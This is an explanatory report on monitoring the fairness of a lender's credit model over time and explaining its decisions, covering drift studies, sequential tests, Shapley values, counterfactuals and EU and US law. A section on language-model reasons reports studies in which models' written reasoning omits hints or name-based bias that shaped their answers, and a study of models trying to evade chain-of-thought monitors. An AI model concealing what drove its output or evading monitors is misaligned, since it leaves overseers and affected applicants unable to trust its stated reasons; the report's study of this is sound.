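*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that, as long as the assumption holds, a model that satisfies equalized odds will still satisfy it after any change in the groups' base rates. This is because *T*, the share of a group's good payers whose features lead to approval, stays the same if the model and the distribution of those payers' features do. The same argument applies to *F*.

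Equal selection rates generally do not survive. Suppose a model approves both groups at the same rate before and after their base rates change. Writing out the formula for each group at both times and subtracting gives

(change in *b*, group A) × (*T* − *F*, group A) = (change in *b*, group B) × (*T* − *F*, group B).

If the model is no better than chance, *T* equals *F* and both sides are zero. Otherwise the two base rates have to change in exactly this proportion, which would be a coincidence. In the lender's model *T* − *F* is 0.6 for both groups, so the gap in selection rates stays constant only if both base rates change by the same number of percentage points.

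Predictive parity, which requires approved applicants in each group to be equally likely to repay, is just as fragile. The share of approved applicants who repay is *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*), which changes nonlinearly with *b*. This share falls from 90% to 75% for group B and stays at 92.3% for group A.

In experiments on synthetic data, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 no matter how far the base rates moved, while the gap in selection rates rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. Asiaee and Aryan also tested a correction that re-estimates the base rates and sets a new cut-off for each group. In one test, it reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 but increased the gap in equalized odds from 0.029 to about 0.15, so anyone who corrects the ratio this way should check how the correction affects good payers.

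The theorem gives a lender some reason to prefer equalized odds, but only if the assumption is realistic. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in true positive rates varied between about 0.01 and 0.08 across test years, and changed most under simulated recession conditions. If only the base rates had changed, that gap would have stayed constant apart from sampling error. In a recession, the relationship between the features and repayment probably changes too, since a steady job may predict repayment less well than before.

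### Ten years of surgical predictions

The best evidence on how fairness changes over a long period comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1,739,666 surgical cases involving about a million patients. They trained three random forest models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured the models' performance in every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

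A second version of each model received updates. A drift detector monitored the calibration of predictions across the whole population. When calibration worsened, an automatic procedure that did not take race or sex into account selected the mildest adjustment that would help. Over the ten years, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

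| Gap between groups | Original model | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White | Widened | Both groups improved, but the new gap remained |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so ended larger than in the original |

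The gaps in specificity (the share of patients without a complication whom the model correctly classes as low-risk) followed the same pattern as the gaps in accuracy. Not every gap changed. For instance, the readmission model became less accurate overall, but the difference between Black and White patients stayed about the same.

The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but stayed about as good for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model helped men more, which restored the gap. Davis and colleagues suggest that the updates favoured men because men accounted for ten times as many cases. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have concluded that fairness improved as the original model got worse and declined when the model was updated, so it also needs to track calibration for each group.

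Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (1% instead of 5%). The models also ran on past records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions. But the study covers a whole national health system for a decade, and it is strong evidence that updating a model based on its overall performance does not reliably keep it fair. The lender should compare the groups again after every update.

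### What to measure and how often

The lender should measure the fairness of the final decisions, including those made by business rules and underwriters, and record the model's own decisions separately so that it can trace a change to its source.

| What to measure for each group | How often | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, missing data and average scores | Weekly | A change that no known event explains |
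| Selection rates and their ratio | After every decision | A sequential test against the 0.90 limit |
| Refusals by rule, and overrides | Monthly | A change in one group but not the other |
| Early missed payments | Monthly | Scores that no longer match repayment |
| True positive rates and calibration | Quarterly, on loans with known outcomes | A gap of more than 3 points in true positive rates |

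The overall approval rate is a poor substitute for each group's selection rate. When group B's selection rate falls from 75% to 60%, the lender's overall approval rate falls only from 77.4% to 74.4%, because group A sends four times as many applications. The overall rate can also change when neither group's rate has, if the mix of applicants shifts. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that the overall approval rate is unaffected by the mix of groups only if the groups have equal selection rates.

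The lender should list in advance the groups it will monitor, including every protected group it can lawfully identify and, where there are enough applicants, combinations such as older women. Tracking regions and sales channels is also useful, since a local problem may show up there before it is visible in a protected group's total.

Auditing on a fixed schedule is not enough. New York City requires an audit of hiring tools every year, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life. Liu points out that neither rule requires a review when the market changes, and argues that market changes should determine when audits happen, instead of the calendar. For the lender, that could mean a full review whenever unemployment rises by a percentage point in a region where one group is concentrated, or whenever it starts lending in a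 new area.

Most changes in the data will be harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a website that suddenly gets fewer visits from young users. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data pipeline, and each calls for a different response. Engineers who receive too many alarms about harmless changes start to ignore the alarms. A dated list of campaigns, data changes and economic events, kept next to the fairness figures, would save the lender much of the work of finding the cause of each change.

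### Small groups

Suppose the lender reviews 100 applications from a group with a 75% selection rate. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 100, or about 4.3 points, so the 95% interval is about ±8.5 points. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 67% or as high as 83%. With Group B's 2,000 applications a month, the margin falls to 1.9 points, but a group with 100 a month would need 20 months to reach the same precision.

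True positive rates are even harder to estimate, because they include only applicants who would repay. If 75 of the 100 applicants would repay and the model approves 90% of them, the margin of error is about 6.8 points, more than twice the lender's three-point tolerance. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about medical models, where the number of people with the disease in the smaller group sets the effective sample size. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients and found that statistical significance tracked a gap's size much better after they divided the gap by the smallest gap the data could detect.

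An audit may find no gap because none exists, because the auditors looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small. The lender should therefore report the smallest gap it could have detected. When 100 applications are compared with a much larger group, a single check has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 12 percentage points or more.

A monitoring team can pool several months of data for small groups, though that delays the discovery of a sudden change. Combining different minorities into one group would be worse, because a gain for one could hide a loss for another. Davis and colleagues left Asian and Native American patients out of their comparisons by race because the quarterly numbers were too small, even in a dataset of 1.7 million cases.

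### Alarms and repeated testing

The simplest alarm goes off when a figure crosses a limit, but it reacts to random dips and may miss a slow decline. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. Narla describes a version that adds up the amount by which the gap in selection rates exceeds 0.11 (a limit of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01) and raises an alarm once the total passes 0.1. With monthly figures, the lender's new gap of 0.18 would add 0.07 a month and set off the alarm in the second month. A gap of 0.12 would take 11 months, and a gap of 0.10 would never set it off.

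Narla tested the rule only on simulated drift, and the alarm level is hard to choose. When Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated patients they happened to draw than on the disease. An alarm level that worked for one set of patients did not work for another.

Repeating an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% level, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly flagging a fair model. If a lender runs an independent test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, and with weekly tests it is 93%. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated an ordinary test on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data, and in some cases the false alarm rate exceeded 50%. They could control the rate by making the test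 stricter with each batch, but the test then took longer to detect real unfairness.

Their alternative is a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone looks at the results. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the model favours group A. The lender pairs each applicant from group B with one from group A. Let *x* be 1 if the model approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and let *y* be the same for group B. After each pair, the sceptic's wealth changes as follows:

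new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (*x* − *y*)).

The stake, λ, is the share of her wealth that she risks, and she must choose it before seeing the pair. Suppose she starts with $1 and always uses a stake of 0.2. If the model approves the group A applicant and refuses the group B applicant, her $1 becomes $1.20. If it then approves both applicants in the next pair, she still has $1.20. If it refuses the group A applicant and approves the group B applicant, her $1.20 drops to $0.96.

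When the selection rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so she cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The lender can therefore check her wealth after every decision and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

This lender does not require equal selection rates. Its limit of 0.90 allows a gap of 7.8 points when group A's rate is 78%, so the bet has to allow for that tolerance:

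new wealth = old wealth × (1 + 0.2 × (*x* − *y* − 0.078)).

After group B's selection rate falls to 60%, the sceptic's wealth grows by about 1.2% per pair on average and reaches $20 after roughly 250 pairs. Group B sends about 67 applications a day, so reaching $20 takes about four days if the bet starts when the rate falls.

If the bet started much earlier, it would take longer to detect a change. The sceptic loses money while the model stays within its limit, and with a fixed stake she would be almost broke after one good month. She would then need a long time to recover after a real change. Chugg and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the stake after each pair. The lender could also give her a new $1 every month and raise the alarm if any month's bet reaches $240. Each bet would have at most a 1-in-240 chance of a false alarm, so the total chance over twelve months would stay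 within 5%. A new bet would take about a week to detect the fall, so the lender would usually learn of it within five weeks.

Sequential tests are more useful for gaps just above the tolerance than for a 15-point fall, which anyone would notice on a chart. When a gap is close to the tolerance, people are tempted to keep checking until a result looks significant. These gaps also take much longer to confirm, because halving the excess over the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

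### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

The lender can run these checks only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. The most direct way to find out is to ask, as was done for race and sex in the Veterans Affairs records. Some people will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who reply, so the lender should track the response rate and treat people who don't answer as a separate category. In the US, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race in applications for ordinary consumer credit, although mortgage lenders must collect this information.

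Lenders can instead infer a person's likely group from information such as surname and address. These guesses tend to understate the gap. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 people labelled as group B belong to group A, and 400 of the 8,000 labelled as group A belong to group B. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the apparent selection rates after the fall are 63.6% and 77.1%. The apparent ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio is 0.77, which fails it. If the errors are related to income, the guesses could either understate or overstate the gap.

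A third option is to study neighbourhoods instead of individuals. Liu used the minority share of each neighbourhood because, in a segregated housing market, a valuation model is most likely to harm minorities through location. This method works well for property tax but less well for personal loans, where a model could treat two neighbours differently and the neighbourhood average would not show it.

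In the EU, the permission described earlier lets the lender process sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 change also covers systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require testing for bias.

The conditions affect how a lender can organise its monitoring. The European Union requires the lender to restrict access to the data, replace names with codes, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed the data. The lender must delete the data at the end of the retention period, even if it has not yet corrected the bias.

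A lender that hires an outside firm to calculate the figures will need legal advice, because the ban on access by other parties is strict. Lenders also can't build a permanent file of applicants' ethnicity. They would do better to have a small team calculate the totals for each group, keep those totals, and delete the individual records on schedule. Sex and age are not among the EU's special categories, so lenders can monitor them under ordinary data protection rules.

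A lender with neither group data nor outcomes has little information for checking fairness. Ferrara notes that mathematicians have proved limits on what anyone can learn about it in that situation.

### Late and missing outcomes

The lender has to wait 24 months to learn whether a loan has defaulted, so it needs earlier signs. It can count missed payments in the first six months, sorting loans by month of application so that it compares loans of the same age. But it should use older loans to check whether early missed payments predict default equally well in each group. If people in group B more often miss one payment and then catch up, counting early missed payments will make them look riskier than they are.

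The lender can also estimate base rates before any outcomes arrive by rearranging the selection-rate formula:

*b* = (selection rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

With a selection rate of 60% and error rates of 90% and 30%, this gives 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, which is correct for the closed employer. Asiaee and Aryan show that this kind of estimate becomes more accurate with more data if the assumption about features holds. With the faulty data feed, however, it also gives 50%, although the true base rate is still 75%. The lender should therefore check the data feed before accepting the estimate.

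Refused applicants are a more serious problem, because the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid, however long it waits. The sample of randomly approved applicants described earlier solves this if the lender weights them correctly. If it approves a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse, each person approved this way counts as 20.

In the original example, the model would refuse 500 people a month in group B. The lender approves 25 of them at random, and about 7.5 would repay on average. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 150 good payers whom the model would refuse, so the true positive rate is 1,350 out of 1,500, or 90%. Chance alone could put a single month's figure anywhere from about 85% to 96%, so the lender needs to pool a year of these loans.

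Chugg and colleagues extend the betting test to data that an organisation collected unevenly, using the same kind of weights. Their method requires every relevant person to have some chance of being in the sample. Without random approvals, refused applicants have no chance, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. The bets must also be smaller when the weights are large, so the test may need far more data to reach a conclusion.

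### Finding the subgroup behind a decline

An alarm about group B doesn't show which members of the group are affected. The analysts could compare every region, occupation and age band, but with 100 comparisons at the 5% level they should expect about five false discoveries.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, offer a more careful method called SHIFT. Analysts first decide how large a subgroup and how large a decline would matter. They then split their data, using a machine learning model on one part to search for people whose predictions have got worse and a statistical test on the other to check whether the decline is real. The split prevents them from finding a pattern and confirming it on the same cases.

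The method tests separately for two causes of decline, a change in the mix of people and a change in outcomes among people with the same features. If either test finds a subgroup with a large decline, the method then looks for a small set of variables that could explain it. A variable remains a candidate unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave many candidates to investigate.

Singh and colleagues took a model that predicted readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at a hospital serving a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency department visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this figure from their records differently. After they corrected this discrepancy, the test for a change in the mix of patients no longer found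 a significant decline in any subgroup.

In another case, a model of public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone improved overall performance but made it worse for some people. An update aimed at the affected subgroup, using only demographic variables, performed slightly better overall than retraining for everyone and avoided much of that harm, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

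Both cases compare places, but the lender could use the same method to compare this year's loans with those from the year of release. It would need outcomes for both periods, so it could explain a decline only after this year's loans have had time to succeed or fail. Until then, the lender can compare features and scores. If group B's scores have fallen mainly among applicants whose records come from one credit bureau, the engineers should examine that bureau's data before anyone retrains the model.

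## Explaining individual decisions

Group statistics can help engineers find a faulty credit bureau feed, but they don't tell a refused applicant why she was refused. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) lists many purposes for explanations, from debugging a model to meeting legal duties, and argues that researchers and practitioners should specify which kind they mean. For a lender, explanations differ mainly in who will read them.

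Suppose the credit bureau has put someone else's missed payment in the applicant's file. She needs to learn that a missed payment counted against her, in words plain enough to recognise the mistake. The reviewer needs the value the model used for each main factor, the source of that value, the distance between the score and the cut-off, and any business rule that applied. To find out whether the same thing happened to other people, an investigator such as an auditor or a regulator needs the model, the method that generated the reasons, and enough records to reproduce both.

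One document can't serve all three. A printout of 60 factors to three decimal places would help the investigator but make the missed payment hard for the applicant to find.

### What European law requires

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Its binding articles restrict solely automated decisions and let people demand human intervention and contest the result. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Selbst and Powles's 2017 argument that the binding rights together require explanation in practice.

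In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of what companies must explain about automated decisions. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release on the case (C-203/22), *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It can do this by indicating how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must let people check whether the data are accurate.

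Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain a decision. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

Having a person sign off on a decision may not exempt it from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A lender whose underwriters nearly always follow a bureau's score should therefore assume that these rules apply.

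Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person played a larger part. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

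It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied generally since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, until December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. Until then, a court might find that the right to an explanation exists but does not yet apply to any system.

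The lender's Irish customers have other rights in the meantime. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that Article 86, the GDPR and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive overlap. The revised directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, lets borrowers request a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment.

### What US law requires

A US lender has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a refusal must come with specific reasons or a notice of the right to get them. Under Regulation B, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

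The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal factor, even if that factor's link to creditworthiness is unclear. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient without "too short".

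The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score caused the refusal, they must be factors in the score. If she passed on score but an underwriter refused her, they must be things the underwriter reviewed. If her score fell in a grey area, they must come from both. If the lender refused her under an automatic rule, it must name the factor in that rule. A lender also can't reuse the "key factors" behind a bureau's credit score, which it must disclose separately under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

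Many guides to AI in lending still cite two CFPB circulars that are no longer in force. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to pick from the checklist on the CFPB's sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The agency's Federal Register notice (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and explains that the agency wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting enforcement to what statutes require.

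The duty that the circulars interpreted remains, because Congress and Regulation B created it. A lender that can't identify the reasons for its model's decision still breaks the law if it guesses at them, though federal action against it is now less likely. State authorities can still act, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

### Using a model that people can read

The most direct way to explain a decision is to use a model simple enough to read. In a scorecard, each factor adds or subtracts points, and anyone can add them up. An additive model is more flexible because it replaces each fixed number of points with a curve, which the lender can print. For example, an increase in borrowing from 80% to 90% of a credit limit can lower the score more than an increase from 10% to 20%.

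The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that if a simple explanation always matched an opaque model, nobody would need the opaque model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and payment history. Rudin and Radin (2019) found that neural networks and simple statistical models differed by less than 1% in accuracy on the data from FICO's 2018 credit-risk competition.

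Rudin's first argument works best against methods that explain a model by approximating it with a simpler one. A statement such as "the model would have approved you with a balance of $500" involves no approximation, and the lender can verify it by running the model. The second argument depends on the task, since no readable scorecard can interpret an X-ray. Small gains in accuracy also matter when a lender handles many applications. If an opaque model approved 91% of the hypothetical lender's good payers instead of 90%, 79 more people a month would get loans they could repay. Simple models can also be hard to read. Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a linear model with many heavily processed features may be no easier to understand than a small neural network.

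Rudin's proposed burden of proof still holds despite these replies, at least for credit. She suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. The lender should build the readable model first, measure how much better the opaque one performs for each group, and keep a record of the comparison.

### The same refusal with two different main reasons

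Even a perfectly readable model doesn't settle what the main reason for a refusal is. Suppose the lender also offers a low-rate loan, which it grants to about 30% of applicants, and scores them with three factors:

log-odds = 1.4 − 0.04 × utilisation + 0.02 × income + 0.10 × account age.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. Utilisation is the percentage of the applicant's credit limit in use, income is in thousands of dollars, and account age is in years. The cut-off is a log-odds of 2.2, or about a 90% chance of repaying.

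An applicant has a utilisation of 70%, an income of $40,000 and accounts that are two years old on average. Her log-odds are −0.4, about a 40% chance, so the lender refuses her. To pick a main reason for the refusal, the lender has to compare her with somebody. The average applicant has a utilisation of 45%, an income of $60,000 and accounts that are seven years old. The average approved applicant has figures of 30%, $75,000 and 20 years. Suppose people who only just pass average 40%, $65,000 and 11 years.

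| Compared with | Utilisation | Income | Account age | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.50 | Utilisation |
| Applicants who only just pass | −1.20 | −0.50 | −0.90 | Utilisation |
| The average approved applicant | −1.60 | −0.70 | −1.80 | Account age |

Each figure is the factor's weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the comparison value. For example, her utilisation is 25 points above the average applicant's, so its figure is 25 × −0.04 = −1.00.

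The arithmetic in all three rows is correct, but the rows lead to different advice. She can pay down her cards this year, but she can do little except wait for her accounts to age. Some approved applicants have held accounts for decades, which raises the approved average and makes her two years look worse.

The CFPB's comments give two acceptable comparisons, with all applicants and with those whose scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. Comparing with the average approved applicant is neither of these, and in this example it produces a different main reason, so a lender using it would have trouble defending that choice. The lender could list every factor if there were only three, but with 60 factors and room for four, the comparison would determine which ones the applicant is told about.

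### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The multiplication in the table works only because the three factors act separately. In most machine learning models, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Suppose the model subtracts a further 0.6 for anyone with both utilisation above 60% and accounts less than three years old. Neither factor alone causes the penalty, so a simple multiplication can't assign it to either one.

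Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team game, offer a solution. Lundberg and Lee adapted them into a popular explanation tool, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Imagine starting with the average applicant and replacing her values with our applicant's, one feature at a time. The score changes at each step, and the size of the change may depend on the order. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

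φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when those features take the applicant's values and the rest take the comparison values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

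In the example, whichever of utilisation and account age comes second triggers the penalty. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each takes half of the 0.6 penalty. Utilisation therefore gets −1.30, account age −0.80 and income −0.40. These add up to −2.50, the entire gap between her score and the average applicant's.

The main arguments for the method are this exact accounting and its ability to work on any model whose scores the lender can calculate. But the number of sets doubles with each feature, so 60 features produce more than a billion billion sets, and software has to sample them or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. The replacement procedure also creates impossible applicants, such as a 21-year-old with 20-year-old accounts, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores them.

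### Showing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval. To find it, the software looks among hypothetical applications that score at or above the cut-off and picks the one closest to the real application. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the Court of Justice suggested something similar in 2025.

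Under the original three-factor score, our applicant needs 2.6 more in log-odds. Changing one factor at a time, she would have to cut her utilisation from 70% to 5%, raise her income to $170,000, or wait 26 years. Cutting her utilisation to 10% and waiting two years would together be just enough. Telling her this is far more useful than giving "length of credit history" as a reason.

Finding the nearest counterfactual requires someone to decide how many points of utilisation equal a year of waiting, and different answers produce different advice. The software must also exclude changes that no one can make, such as becoming younger. A counterfactual describes how the model would score different data, which doesn't necessarily show how to become a better borrower. Someone who closes her newest account to raise the average age of her accounts may be just as likely to default as before.

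The US notice still needs principal reasons, so the lender can't send a counterfactual instead. It can send both.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six explanation methods to the same models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often differed about which features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 practitioners they interviewed had run into this at work and tended to resolve it by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, like the comparisons in the table above. But the disagreement lets a lender choose whichever explanation it prefers.

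A lender could also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that recognised the impossible applicants that explanation tools create and applied a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. One credit model decided on gender alone, yet its explanations often ranked a harmless feature first. In 2021, Slack and colleagues showed that counterfactuals can be manipulated too, by training models whose suggested changes looked equally demanding for two groups, although a tiny alteration to the data revealed much easier changes for one of them. An investigator who has only the explanations could miss either trick, but running the model on real applications and changing only the applicant's sex would quickly expose the first.

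An explanation that was accurate when it was given can become wrong after the model is retrained. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2022), Black, Wang and colleagues retrained neural networks from a different random starting point, or with one training record removed. Counterfactuals that had worked on the old network often failed on the new one.

Readable models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose our applicant cuts her utilisation to 10% and waits two years, which brings her score to exactly 2.2. Meanwhile, the lender retrains the model, and the weight on utilisation changes from −0.04 to −0.035. The constant falls to 1.175, so that the average applicant's score stays the same. Our applicant now scores 2.025, or about an 88% chance of repaying, and the lender refuses her again. The lender should either tell applicants that a counterfactual is not a promise or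 honour it for a fixed period.

### Reasons written by language models

A lender might use a language model to read bank statements, recommend a decision or draft the refusal letter. These models write fluent reasons for their answers, and many write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but both may have little to do with what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

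Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a task closer to lending in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to screen job candidates whose CVs differed only in names that suggested race and sex. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

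Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written steps. But a name or a postcode can sway a credit decision without any written steps, so this finding offers little reassurance about discrimination. Newer models have replaced the ones in all these tests, and the percentages may not apply to them, so the lender would need to test whichever model it uses.

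The test should change the model's inputs and check the effect on the output, instead of relying on the model's own explanation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* adapts this counterfactual method to generative AI by looking for changes to a prompt that change a property of the output. For letters explaining decisions, it is safer to have the scoring system select the reasons and the language model only phrase them.

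### Checks on live explanations

The lender should test explanations in production, because a reason can be wrong even when the score is right. Each month, it can pick 200 refusals at random and run the first three checks below on each. These checks need records detailed enough to rebuild the decision.

| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the contributions | They don't add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score |
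| Run the counterfactual through the whole system, including the business rules | The system still refuses the changed application |
| Compare the letter with the decision record | The letter omits a principal factor or names one from the wrong stage |
| Repeat the explanation with a new random seed and with the other accepted comparison | The listed reasons change more often than the lender agreed to tolerate |
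| After retraining, explain a fixed set of old applications again | Reasons change for many people whose scores barely moved |
| Change the name or postcode in a language model's input | The answer changes and the stated reasons don't mention why |

The lender should also compare reasons between groups. If "insufficient credit history" suddenly becomes twice as common in group B, a data feed may have lost some records. Ferrara describes a more general test, in which a second model predicts each person's group from the Shapley values for that person's decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is relying on different factors for different groups, even if their approval rates are equal. This standard is strict, because if one group has lower incomes, its income contributions will differ even when the same formula applies to everyone. A positive result therefore calls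 for an investigation but doesn't by itself establish discrimination.

Even if the lender finds no errors in 200 letters, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean about 34 wrong letters a month among its 2,260 refusals. Rare reason codes may not appear in the sample, so the lender should check some letters for every code it uses. If a code is wrong, the lender can hold the affected letters while engineers correct the fault, as long as each applicant still hears within the 30 days.

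## Making human intervention work

A reviewer with an accurate explanation can still accept a wrong decision or overturn a correct one. European and British law nevertheless treats human intervention as one of the main protections against automated decisions. The lender has to design the intervention to satisfy the law and also to improve decisions, which is the harder of the two.

### What the law requires

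Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. When the lender relies on the contract or on her consent, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the lender even if no applicant invokes it.

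That reading comes from the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman asked the credit bureau SCHUFA for the data it held on her after another company refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the factors and weights secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw a gap in this arrangement, since the bureau would owe her no details because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't provide them because it didn't have them.

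The CJEU closed the gap by ruling, as described earlier, that a score can itself be the automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A lender's override records could therefore become evidence in a similar case.

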